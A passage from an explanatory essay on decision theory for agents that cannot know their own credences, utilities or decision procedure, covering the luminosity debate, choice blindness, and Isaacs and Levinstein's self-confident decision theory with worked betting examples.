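# Decision theory for agents that cannot read their own decision procedure

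## What an agent can fail to know about how it decides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. In the standard theory, an agent's decision situation consists of its actual credences, its actual utilities and the acts available to it. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An available act is something the agent could really do at the moment of choice. The agent's decision procedure is whatever in the agent turns its decision situation into an act, such as a rule it follows, a program it runs or a process in its brain.

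Textbook problems describe the decision situation and tacitly assume that the agent knows this description too. Real agents aren't given one. People misjudge what they want and how sure they are, and a complicated machine may have no part that keeps track of what the rest is doing. What should such an agent do, and could it choose as well as an agent that had examined its own workings?

### The two standard formulas

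Write c for the agent's credences, u for its utilities, a for an act and s for a state of the world. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on performing them:

EDT: V(a) = Σₛ c(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here c(s | a) is the agent's credence in s on the supposition that it does a. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their expected effects:

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ c(a → s) · u(a, s)

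where c(a → s) is the agent's credence that s would come about if it did a.

On most everyday choices the two agree. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.3 that it will rain, and has to take her umbrella or leave it. A dry day without the umbrella is worth 10 to her, a dry day with it 8, a wet day with it 6, and a wet day without it 0. Umbrellas do not cause rain, and for now suppose that her picking one up is no sign of rain either. Then both formulas use 0.3 throughout:

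take: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4
leave: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

Ruth takes the umbrella, on either theory.

The theories disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose damp air makes Ruth's knee ache, too faintly for her to notice, and the ache inclines her to take the umbrella. Over the years she has noticed that rain is more common when she takes it, so her credence in rain is 0.6 given that she takes it and 0.1 given that she leaves it. If her credence that she will take it is 0.4, her overall credence in rain is still 0.3. Under EDT, taking it scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 and leaving it scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she should leave it. Under CDT the scores are unchanged, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain.

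In the simple version, taking the umbrella scores higher than leaving it whenever Ruth's credence in rain is above 0.25. At 0.2, taking it scores 7.6 and leaving it scores 8. If Ruth cannot tell whether her credence is 0.3 or 0.2, the formulas still give an answer, because they use her actual credence rather than the one she thinks she has. But she cannot tell what that answer is. The philosophers Isaacs and Levinstein make the general point in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*. If a coherent agent is certain of its credences, utilities and available acts, and certain which acts are rational given any such combination, it will be certain which of its acts are rational. Without that certainty about itself, it may not know which of its acts are rational, even if it understands decision theory perfectly.

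### Hidden states, large structures and uncomputed consequences

An agent can fail to know how it decides because it cannot observe its own state. It can be wrong about its desires. Isaacs and Levinstein mention people who think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and who are surprised to find themselves eating another cookie. Credences are also hard to observe, since nobody can feel the difference between 0.523924357 and 0.523924358. An agent can even be wrong about which acts are available to it. In one of their cases, John thinks he can pick up $100 from the pavement, but when he bends down his back gives out, and he spends three days in traction. This kind of mistake is awkward for decision theory because John cannot hedge against it by reaching part of the way down for part of the money.

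An agent may also be unable to read its whole decision procedure because the procedure is too large. Suppose it chooses by looking up its situation in an enormous table that lists an act for every situation it could meet. It can read any row, but not all of them. Some questions about itself, such as "do I ever break a promise when nobody would find out?", depend on the whole table, so the agent can answer them only by sampling rows and generalising.

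An agent may also have a short, complete description of its procedure and still be unable to work out what the description implies. Suppose a program follows the rule "take the umbrella if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is even". The program can read the whole rule but has no feasible way of finding out what it will do. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Standard probability theory accommodates it less well than ignorance of a desire. Ruth can have coherent credences about what she wants, but a coherent agent could not be unsure about a digit of pi, because the theory requires credence 1 in whatever follows logically from one's certainties.

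Better instruments would help an agent observe a hidden state, more time would help it read a large structure, and more computing power would help it work out a consequence it has not yet computed. A human plausibly needs all three.

### Can careful attention remove the ignorance?

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that an agent can fail to know its own state without being careless. He called a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, the agent is in a position to know that it obtains, and he argued that only trivial conditions, such as the condition that one exists, are luminous. He was arguing against a tradition, which philosophers trace to Descartes, that we can always know our own minds, or at least our present feelings and thoughts.

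*Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013) gives the clearest version of the argument. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. The argument divides the morning into milliseconds (21.6 million of them if it lasts six hours). She warms far too little from one millisecond to the next to notice the change. The argument then uses four claims.

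1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she does feel cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

These claims cannot all be true. She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows it, and so by the margin for error she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, when by hypothesis she feels hot. The claims about dawn and noon only describe the case, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

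Williamson derives the margin for error from the idea that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that someone who knows a thing could not easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan gives the example of a woman looking at a window over which a prankster has hung a screen showing rain. It happens to be raining outside, so her belief that it is raining is true, but she would have believed the same had the rain just stopped, so she does not know it. Likewise, at the last moment when the woman in the earlier example feels cold, she does not know that she does. A millisecond later she is in almost exactly the same state, and if she still believes that she feels cold, she is wrong.

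In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) challenges that "if". Safety rules out false beliefs in similar cases, but it allows similar cases in which the thing is false and the agent does not believe it. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, and safety gives no reason to deny that she knew right up to the end. Assuming that belief always carries over from one millisecond to the next would close the gap, but then she would still believe at noon that she felt cold. (This is the paradox of the heap: if removing one grain never makes the difference, a single grain is a heap.) Berker also points out that many defenders of luminosity think that feelings and beliefs about feelings are connected by their very nature. On the weakest version of this view, someone who has done everything she can to decide whether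 she feels cold believes that she does only if she does. An argument that tacitly assumes the opposite begs the question.

Srinivasan replies in two stages, building on Williamson's own defence. She first sets aside the constitutive connection. Whether a belief is safe depends on what could easily have happened as well as what did happen, and creatures like us tend to believe the same things in very similar circumstances. So even if the woman stopped believing she felt cold exactly when she stopped feeling cold, she could easily have gone on believing it a little longer. Berker had objected that repeated steps of this kind lead to a possible being who feels as if she were in the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan allows that such a being is possible, so long as she is remote from any ordinary person.

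Srinivasan then grants the connection and moves from belief to confidence. Suppose that believing something means being at least 80% confident of it. At the last moment when the woman feels cold, she is 80% confident that she does. A millisecond later her confidence is 79%, which no longer counts as belief, but she is still highly confident of something false. On a stricter notion of safety, this means she didn't know she was cold a millisecond earlier. To make the stricter notion plausible, Srinivasan describes an observer who is 70% confident that the nearer of two rows is a row of barns, and 69% confident that the row behind it is too, though that row is fake. If the threshold for belief is 70%, all of the observer's beliefs are true, but it would still be odd to say she knows that the nearer row is barns.

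Berker thinks the stricter notion is too demanding, because we could want nothing more from someone whose confidence that she is cold falls exactly in step with the cold itself. Srinivasan disagrees. A man whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always matches how full it is will be 20% confident when the glass is one-fifth full, which makes him a poor judge of whether it is half full. She concedes that a creature could be luminous if its confidence jumped straight from 0 to 80% at the exact moment the condition began. Her claim is about creatures whose confidence changes gradually, so it is partly an empirical claim about how an agent works.

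Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, accepts the stricter notion for the sake of argument and still defends luminosity, relying on a particular account of the concepts people use to think about their own experiences. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, holds that no version of the anti-luminosity argument, including Srinivasan's, has yet succeeded.

Whether feelings such as cold are luminous is therefore an open question, but luminosity is harder to defend for credences and utilities. Suppose clouds gather during the morning and Ruth's credence in rain rises gradually from 0.1 to above 0.25. If Williamson is right, there is a moment at which she ought to take the umbrella but is in no position to know it. A defender of luminosity could again appeal to a constitutive connection, but Isaacs and Levinstein observe that it would have to be stronger than Berker's,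 which holds only for someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold. To guarantee that agents always know their decision situations, people would have to be certain that their credence is x whenever it is x, even when they make a snap judgement, and hardly anyone believes that. Even if Williamson's sweeping conclusion is false, decision theory has a problem as long as some agents are sometimes unsure of their own credences, desires or options.

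### An experiment on reasons for choosing

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test how well people keep track of their own choices. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of female faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face that the participant had just rejected, and then asked the participant to explain the choice.

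Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, this rate was no higher than 27%. Including participants who reported a suspicion later, no more than 26% of all switches were detected. Across the whole experiment, participants detected switches no more often with dissimilar pairs than with similar ones. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

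The participants' explanations reveal more than the detection rates. Three raters, who did not know in which trials the faces had been switched, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the participant had never made. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and colleagues give the example of someone who chose a blonde woman and then explained the choice by the substituted woman's dark hair. A few explanations fitted only the face originally chosen, so traces of the real choice survived.

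The experiment is a reason not to treat a person's sincere, fluent account of why she chose as good evidence of what her decision procedure did, because people can give such an account of a choice they never made. It doesn't prove that the participants were ignorant of their preferences when they pointed. They may have known which face they liked and forgotten it seconds later, and little depended on the choice. The researchers drew no conclusion about the mechanism.

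### Access and sensitivity

An agent has access to a fact about itself if it can represent that fact and reason from it. A choice is sensitive to a fact if it depends on that fact, whether or not the agent has access to it. Whether a thermostat switches on the heating depends on the temperature, for example, but the thermostat has no thoughts about temperature. An agent can also have access to a fact that its choice is not sensitive to. A man may know that he is afraid of flying and still book the flight he would have booked without the fear.

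Ruth cannot tell whether her credence in rain is 0.3 or 0.2, so she has no access to that credence, but her choice may still be sensitive to it. If her credence is 0.3 and her brain works as the formulas of decision theory require, she will pick up the umbrella. Ordinary decision theory therefore already relies on sensitivity without access. Its formulas take her actual credences and utilities as inputs, and her opinions about those inputs matter only to the extent that they bear on what will happen.

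Isaacs and Levinstein illustrate this with a robot called Hal. Hal's builder lacks the materials to make him certain of his own credences, utilities and options, but she can still install any function from these to an act. The function takes Hal's actual credences as input, so she can make his behaviour depend on the very facts he cannot find out. In principle, she could also make his acts depend on his height, even if he had no idea how tall he was, but that would require an input beyond the usual ones in decision theory.

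An agent's act can easily depend on a fact only if the fact is already present somewhere in the agent, as Ruth's credence is, and can influence the act from there. The program whose rule mentions the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi does not contain that digit. It would have to calculate the digit before its act could depend on it, and it would never finish the calculation.

### Three rules for an agent without access

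Let K be the truth about whatever the agent cannot find out about its own structure, such as its decision situation or its decision procedure. The idea that an agent should choose in light of K, even without access to it, has at least three interpretations.

The conditioning rule leaves the agent's credences and utilities unchanged and computes expected utility from those credences conditional on K. The EDT version replaces c(s | a) with c(s | a, K), and the CDT version replaces c(a → s) with c(a → s | K). The agent need not believe K and never learns it. Isaacs and Levinstein defend self-confident decision theory, the form of this rule in which K describes the agent's actual decision situation.

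Under the learning rule, the agent does what it would do if it learned K. Learning K may itself change the agent's desires, mood or abilities, and the rule prescribes the act the agent would perform after any such changes.

Under the advice rule, the agent does what a better-informed version of itself would advise it to do. The adviser has access to K, but the agent does not. Philosophers who work on ideal advisers have studied such rules.

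The learning rule and the advice rule are counterfactual idealisations, since each refers to a decision or a piece of advice that would exist only if the agent had access it lacks. The conditioning rule uses only the credences the agent already has.

The ordinary calculation and the conditioning rule can favor different options. Suppose Ruth has been asked to give a speech, and she can speak freely, speak from notes, or decline. A free speech that goes well is worth 10 to her, a speech from notes that goes well 8, a speech that goes badly 0, and declining 4. Her credence that the speech would go well is 0.8 if she speaks freely and 0.85 if she uses notes, so the ordinary calculation gives 8 for speaking freely, 6.8 for notes and 4 for declining. Here K is the fact that Ruth has a strong fear of audiences, which she has never noticed and thinks unlikely. Conditional on K, her credence in success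 is only 0.2 for speaking freely and 0.7 for notes. The scores become 2, 5.6 and 4, so by the conditioning rule she should speak from notes.

Suppose next that discovering the fear would make it worse. Once Ruth knew of it, her credence in success would be 0.1 for speaking freely and 0.4 for using notes. Speaking freely would score 1, using notes 3.2 and declining 4, so she would decline. By the learning rule, she should decline now, even though she hasn't discovered the fear.

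An adviser who knew of the fear might tell Ruth to bring notes without saying why, which agrees with the conditioning rule. But the adviser might also know that Ruth would then leave the notes in her bag and speak freely, for an expected value of 2. If Ruth would follow advice to decline, which is worth 4, the adviser might recommend that instead. So the advice rule gives no definite answer until we specify what else the adviser knows, whose desires the adviser serves, and whether the adviser recommends the best act or gives the advice with the best results.

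## Betting on one's own degree of belief

The conditioning rule makes the most difference when a choice's outcome depends on the agent's own state of mind. The simplest such choice is a bet. Isaacs and Levinstein (*Mind*, 2024) use bets to argue that standard decision theory is sometimes wrong and that self-confident decision theory should replace it.

### A bet that Jane cannot win

Jane, the agent in the main example, has credence 1/2 that it will rain, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her. A bookmaker offers her a bet in which she gains $2 if it stays dry and loses $1 if it rains. The expected value is 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = $0.50, so she takes the bet. It rains, and she loses a dollar. This is bad luck, since someone with the same credences, utilities and options could take the same bet on a dry day and win.

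Now suppose Jane's credence in rain is 1/2, but she is only 50% sure that it is. The bookmaker will pay her $2 if her credence in rain is anything other than 1/2, and she must pay $1 if it is 1/2. The expected value is again $0.50, so she takes this bet too and loses a dollar. Given her credences, she could still have won a bet on the weather, but she could not have won this one, because it depends only on her credence in rain.

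Isaacs and Levinstein rule out such bets with a principle they call Anti-Futility. It says that when choosing between two acts, a rational agent will not choose one that must lead to a worse outcome than the other, given the agent's actual decision situation. Jane violates this principle if she bets on her own credence, because in every world where her decision situation is the actual one, accepting the bet leaves her a dollar poorer than declining would. But accepting maximises her expected utility, so Anti-Futility is inconsistent with the rule that a rational agent always maximises expected utility.

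Anti-Futility resembles the principle of dominance, which forbids an act that is worse than another in every state the agent considers possible. Dominance does not forbid Jane's bet, because she thinks her credence might be, for example, 0.4, in which case she would win $2. Anti-Futility excludes this possibility because her credence is not in fact 0.4, so it forbids more than dominance does.

The case for the principle is mostly intuitive. Isaacs and Levinstein find it very strange that the facts that make a bet rational could also guarantee that it loses. A defender of expected utility could reply that an agent is not at fault for ignoring a guarantee she cannot know about. Isaacs and Levinstein compare Jane's uncertainty to uncertainty about a logical truth, because a bookmaker can exploit both in the same way. But Jane's credences are coherent, unlike those of someone who doubts a logical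 truth. If she has made a mistake, it must be in how she turns her credences into choices.

Philosophers have long held that beliefs are luminous, according to *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo 2025). Even if they are right, Jane might not have tried to find out what her credence is.

### Conditioning on the actual decision situation

The formal model starts with a set of worlds, Ω, which contains every way things might be for all the agent can tell. In a textbook problem, the agent has the same credences, utilities and available acts in all of these worlds. Here they can differ from world to world. At each world w she has a credence function c, a utility function u and a set of available acts A, and together these are her decision situation at w:

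d(w) = ⟨c, u, A⟩

Let "D = d(w)" be the proposition that her decision situation is the one she has at w. If w is the actual world, her self-confident credences are her actual credences conditional on this truth:

c*(·) = c(· | D = d(w))

To compute c*, take her credences, remove every world in which her decision situation is different, and scale up what remains until it adds up to 1. The self-confident versions of EDT and CDT use c* where the standard formulas use c:

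self-confident EDT: V*(a) = Σₛ c*(s | a) · u(a, s)
self-confident CDT: U*(a) = Σₛ c*(a → s) · u(a, s)

Jane has credence 1/2 that her credence in rain is 1/2, but c* assigns this proposition probability 1. Taking the bet therefore scores −1 and declining scores 0, so she should decline. A self-confident agent will pay anything up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if her decision situation is what it actually is, however much she doubts that it is. For propositions that have no bearing on her decision situation, c* and c agree, so she bets as a standard agent would.

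Jane does not need access to c*, because her decision situation determines it. She acts as if she were certain of something she doubts, but this cannot mislead her, because the actual world is never one that c* leaves out.

By the usual definition of conditional credence, c* exists only if the agent gives some credence to her actual decision situation. Someone who thinks her credence in rain is around 0.5, with no exact value standing out, gives credence 0 to each exact value, so c* doesn't exist for her. To avoid this, Isaacs and Levinstein add an axiom in an appendix that the agent always gives her actual situation some credence. This is a substantial assumption. In a model with four worlds, the agent can have at most four different credence functions, one for each world, though there are infinitely many ways to spread credence over four worlds. In such a model, her real credences have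 to be among the few she considers.

The other gap is that d(w) has no entry for a decision function, although Isaacs and Levinstein write that a self-confident agent will also bet at any odds that her decision function is what it actually is. Suppose Jane is unsure whether she follows EDT or CDT. She could have the same credences, utilities and options either way, so conditioning on d(w) need not remove her doubt. The result they describe would require adding the decision function to d(w).

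### Two bets that lose money in every world

The bookmaker who sold Jane a bet on her own credence had to know what that credence was. Isaacs and Levinstein also describe a pair of bets that will lose her money even if the bookmaker doesn't know it. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and either way she is 50% sure that her credence is 0.6. She spreads her credence over four possible worlds as follows.

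| | Rain, credence 0.6 | Rain, credence 0.4 | Dry, credence 0.6 | Dry, credence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If her credence in rain is 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| If her credence in rain is 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The bookmaker offers her two bets, each costing 25 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Bet 1 wins if her credence in rain is 0.4 and it rains. Bet 2 wins if her credence in rain is 0.6 and it stays dry.

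If her credence in rain is 0.6, she has credence 0.3 that Bet 1 will win, so it is worth 30 cents to her and she buys it. She has credence 0.2 that Bet 2 will win, so she declines it. But Bet 1 can win only if her credence in rain is 0.4. If her credence in rain is 0.4, her credences in the two bets winning are swapped, and she buys only Bet 2, which can win only if her credence in rain is 0.6. She therefore loses 25 cents in all four worlds.

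A Dutch book is normally a fixed set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Someone with coherent credences who maximises expected utility will never buy one, and neither does Jane. If she bought Bet 1 in every world, she would sometimes win. She always loses because the bet that looks good to her varies between worlds. Isaacs and Levinstein call this a fixed-option Dutch book, in which the agent is offered the same bets at the same prices in every world and her choices among them guarantee a loss.

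Now suppose Jane uses c*. If her credence in rain is 0.6, she removes the two worlds in which it is 0.4. The remaining worlds have probabilities of 0.3 for rain and 0.2 for a dry day, which scale up to 0.6 and 0.4. Bet 1 is now worth nothing to her and Bet 2 is worth 40 cents, so she buys Bet 2. If her credence is 0.4, Bet 1 is worth 40 cents and Bet 2 is worth nothing, so she buys Bet 1. In every world she buys the bet she would otherwise have declined.

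| World | Jane uses c | Jane uses c* |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, credence 0.6 | buys Bet 1, loses 25¢ | buys Bet 2, loses 25¢ |
| Rain, credence 0.4 | buys Bet 2, loses 25¢ | buys Bet 1, gains 75¢ |
| Dry, credence 0.6 | buys Bet 1, loses 25¢ | buys Bet 2, gains 75¢ |
| Dry, credence 0.4 | buys Bet 2, loses 25¢ | buys Bet 1, loses 25¢ |

The protection is general because each bet that a self-confident agent buys has an expected value of at least zero according to c*, and so does the total. The bets together therefore cannot lose money in every world to which c* gives any credence. All of those worlds share her actual decision situation, so she buys the same bets in all of them, and in at least one she does not lose money.

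Not everyone who is unsure of her credences is open to a fixed-option Dutch book. Let X be any uncertain quantity, such as the number of inches of rain in Seattle over the next ten years, and let E(X) be the agent's expectation of it. She trusts herself if, for every quantity X and every number x,

E(X | E(X) ≥ x) ≥ x

A standard agent is exploitable if, in some world, her expectation on the supposition that she expects at least x is below x. This happens to Jane when her credence in rain is 0.4. On the supposition that her credence is 0.6, her credence in rain is still only 0.4, because she gives no weight to her own opinion. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think she is necessarily unreasonable. If her credences are as opaque to her as a stranger's, she may have good grounds for distrusting them.

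### Ignorance without a guaranteed loss

Philosophers seem to have published little in direct reply to the theory, but Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, give an example that helps distinguish Anti-Futility from the Dutch book. An agent knows that if a fair coin lands heads she will be certain of heads, and that if it lands tails her credence in heads will be 0.5. The coin lands tails. She cannot infer that it landed tails from her own uncertainty, because she is not sure that she is uncertain and has credence 0.5 that she is certain of heads.

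This agent trusts herself, and Zollman and Dorst find that no fixed-option Dutch book can exploit her, but she still violates Anti-Futility. Suppose a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins her $2 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. After tails, the bet is worth 50 cents to her, so she takes it. But the coin landed tails in every world that shares her decision situation, so she was sure to lose. A bookmaker who made the same offer however the coin landed would not be sure to profit, because after heads she would take the bet and win.

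The example also shows how much the self-confident rule can give an agent. After tails, c* assigns probability 1 to tails, so she would stake everything on it, though she has no idea how the coin landed. Her choice can depend on her own uncertainty, which is a perfect record of the toss, even though she cannot read it.

Zollman and Dorst stress that it matters whether the agent knows that she reliably acts on her credences. If she does, her acts are evidence of her credences. Suppose Jane is certain that she buys Bet 1 only when her credence in rain is 0.6. Then, conditional on buying it, she is certain that it will lose, so under standard EDT she should decline. The pair of 25-cent bets therefore works only if Jane does not treat her purchase as a sign of her credence. The bet on whether her credence is exactly 1/2 is less vulnerable to this reply, because her decision depends on how sure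 she is of that credence, and she could be equally unsure whatever the credence was.

Zollman and Dorst conclude that an agent's ignorance of her credences is likely to have lasting effects of this kind only if the link between her credences and her acts is somewhat unreliable, or she believes it is. They discuss a model from cognitive science in which people act on samples rather than on exact probabilities. But an unreliable link would also be a problem for the self-confident rule, which requires Jane's exact credences to control what she does.

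Philosophers also disagree about whether a guaranteed loss is always a sign of incoherence. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that an agent is incoherent only if she would accept a set of bets that loses under any interpretation of the claims involved. Jane's $1 loss depends on what the words "my credence in rain is 1/2" mean. If those words meant that Paris is in Spain, the bookmaker would owe her $2, so by this test she is not incoherent. *Dutch Books and Logical Form* replies that Mahtani's test fails to support some highly plausible requirements of coherence and does not undermine the Dutch book argument for knowing one's own credences. Isaacs and Levinstein need not take a side, since they already grant that Jane's credences are coherent.

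### Good's theorem

If Jane could choose her own decision rule, would she choose the self-confident one? Isaacs and Levinstein argue that she would, and they rely on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. People usually take it to mean that free information never has negative expected value. Strictly, it concerns which credences an agent would prefer to use. Divide the possible worlds into cells, so that each world belongs to exactly one cell E. Then

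Σ c(E) · maxₐ EU(a | E) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

where the sum runs over all the cells. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the best single act. The left-hand side is the expected utility of choosing the best act for whichever cell is the true one. It cannot be lower, because the best single act is also available in each cell.

Decision situations divide up the worlds in this way, so the theorem applies to them. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is 0.6. By her own credences, her best single choice is to buy Bet 1, which is worth 5 cents after its cost. If her credence is 0.6, Bet 2 is better and is worth 15 cents. If it is 0.4, Bet 1 is better and is worth 35 cents, because she thinks rain 60% likely even in that case. She gives each case credence 0.5, so choosing the better bet for the true cell is worth 25 cents on average. This comparison holds even if she does not learn which cell is true.

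The theorem assumes that the agent's acts neither provide evidence about the state of the world nor influence it. Without this assumption, some agents will pay to remain ignorant. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there, while one who follows CDT takes both, because her choice cannot change what is in them.

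In their version, the experimenters will tell the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. If she follows EDT and knows the contents, she will take both boxes, whatever the contents are. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she does not pay, she can expect 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. She therefore pays, because she will then take only the opaque box and can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1 = $989,999.

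An EDT agent may pay to spoil information she will never use. In another of Isaacs and Levinstein's cases, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture a prisoner if it lands tails. A light then flashes in two rounds, and each time it is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever the prisoner sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red, and he then forgets the round. He is certain he will make the same choice every time. A red light makes him 90% confident of torture if he does not pay, but less confident if he does, because he may already have rigged the flash he is seeing. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying cannot affect the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this reasoning depends on a disputed view about what to believe after possible memory loss.

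So an agent who follows EDT will not always prefer to use better-informed credences, and some philosophers say the same of CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that a preference for less-informed credences would only show that the theory behind it is irrational. On any standard measure, an agent must expect her credences to be at least as accurate after conditioning on a truth as they were before. They argue that more accurate credences cannot credibly be worse for making decisions. This argument is weaker than the theorem. Someone who thinks it rational to take only the opaque box will not accept it, because she thinks that what agents learn by looking inside usually leaves them poorer.

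The theorem also covers only credences specified by their values. If Jane's credence function is a particular list of numbers, that list favours using those same numbers conditional on the true cell. It need not favour using "my credences, whatever they are" conditional on the true cell, as Isaacs and Levinstein admit in a footnote. For example, suppose someone offers Jane a new bet that pays 30 cents if her credence in rain is 0.6. If her credence is 0.4, the bet instead pays her $1 if it rains and costs her $1 if it stays dry.

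If her credence is 0.6, she accepts this bet under either rule. If it is 0.4, the standard calculation gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 cents, so she accepts. The self-confident calculation gives 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 cents, so she declines. If she compares the rules when her credence is actually 0.6, she thinks rain is 60% likely even on the supposition that her credence is 0.4, so she would want to accept in that case too. By her credences, the standard rule is then worth 25 cents and the self-confident rule only 15. If her credence is actually 0.4, the self-confident rule is still worth 15 cents but the standard rule is worth only 5, so which rule she prefers depends on the credence she is unsure of.

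### A structure with N hidden states

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction between a credence function specified by its values and an expert's opinions, whatever they are. One of their examples has two possible worlds, and in each the expert has credence 0.2 in the actual world and 0.8 in the other. If the expert bets on the world it considers more likely, it always loses. But its credences differ between the two worlds, so conditional on having those credences, it is certain of the truth. Dorst and colleagues call the expert with these conditional credences the informed expert, and construct it just as Isaacs and Levinstein construct c*.

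The gain can be much larger in a bigger structure. Suppose an agent contains a hidden structure with N possible states, which it considers equally likely, and it can win a prize of 1 by naming the actual state. Every answer has an expected value of 1/N without conditioning, but the correct answer has an expected value of 1 conditional on the truth about the structure. If the structure is a row of 20 on-off switches, N is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so conditioning raises the expected value of the correct answer from less than one millionth to 1.

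A machine that makes this choice is easy to build for 20 switches. An engineer could wire each switch to a lamp on the front and count the pattern of lamps as the answer. The machine would always name the right state without having any beliefs about switches. But the answer must carry as much information as the structure contains, so a machine with a billion switches would need a billion wires, or a scanner that read 1,000 switches a second for eleven and a half days. The formula gives 1 in both cases because it subtracts nothing for reading the switches. If reading each of n switches reduces the payoff by q, naming the state is worth 1 − qn, which beats a guess only if qn is less than 1 − 1/N.

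Isaacs and Levinstein could reply that their rule conditions only on credences, utilities and available acts, which already affect what the agent does. But Jane's choice can depend on a credence without any part of her registering what that credence is. For her to bet by c*, some part of her must identify the hypothesis that correctly describes her credences and discard the others. That part must therefore have access to her credences, even if the rest of her does not.

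The rest of her also probably could not stay ignorant for long. Suppose 20 switches encode the decision situation of Hal, the robot whose builder cannot make him certain of his own state. If Hal knew that he was self-confident and could observe his own choices, someone could offer him a bet on each switch, and he would always take the right side. After 20 bets he would know what state he had been in when he started. Isaacs and Levinstein stipulate that Hal is also uncertain of his decision function, and their example depends on this. The self-confident rule can keep benefiting an ignorant agent only if the agent does not know that it follows the rule or cannot learn from watching itself.

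### Can an agent follow a rule it cannot apply?

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1991 that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. He asked for "a story from the inside of an agent", but c* seems to be a story from the outside. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a self-confident agent may be unable to explain what she does. For the chance to gain a nickel, she will bet her life that she is in exactly the decision situation she is in, even though she will probably expect to die.

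Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard decision theory does not meet Jackson's demand either. If Ruth cannot tell whether her credence in rain is 0.3 or 0.2, she cannot use the standard formulas to decide what to do. The standard theory gives even less guidance to someone who is wrong about which acts are available to her. They think that an agent who is unsure of her decision situation is like a sleepwalker under any decision theory, and that she might as well be a sleepwalker who takes winning bets. They add that the self-confident rule is sometimes easier to follow. Someone deciding whether to smoke, or whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths, may find that the rule gives the same answer in every decision situation she might be in.

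The reply establishes that no decision theory gives perfect guidance, but small mistakes about oneself tend to do much less harm under the standard theory. If Ruth's credence in rain is 0.3 and she mistakes it for 0.2, she leaves her umbrella at home and loses 0.4 units of expected utility. Suppose instead that a woman is 70% sure which decision situation she is in, and tries to follow the self-confident rule by betting her life against a nickel that her best guess is right. By her own credences, she has a 30% chance of dying. The rule is safe only if her choice depends directly on her actual situation, not on her opinion of it. Isaacs and Levinstein count an agent as following a theory if she does what it prescribes, whatever her reasons. In that sense Hal can follow the rule because his builder made him that way, but someone who applies it deliberately may do better to use the standard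 theory.

### Why not condition on everything?

If an agent should act as though she were certain of her credences, the same reasoning suggests that she should act as though she were certain of her height. Suppose a man is 180 cm tall but thinks he is probably shorter, and bets that he is. If we hold his height fixed, he must lose, just as Jane must lose if we hold her credences fixed. Taken to the limit, this reasoning leads to a rule that nobody could follow, on which an agent acts as though she were certain of every truth. Isaacs and Levinstein call this rule actuality-confidence.

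They answer that the self-confident rule needs only the standard tools of decision theory, which do not include heights. They do not object to the other rules in principle, and they think height-confidence may be a good idea for an agent whose acts can depend on its height. They say one has to decide what tools a decision theory may use before asking which decision theory is right.

This makes the boundary partly a matter of convention. The two facts still differ in practice, because an agent that chooses on the basis of its credences must already have some route from them to its acts, but would need a new route from its height. The hidden structure that produces an agent's choices does not fit neatly on either side of the boundary. A brain's wiring affects every choice its owner makes, yet it is not an entry in d(w), so conditioning on it requires going beyond the standard equipment, as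 it does with height.

### What counts as the agent's credence

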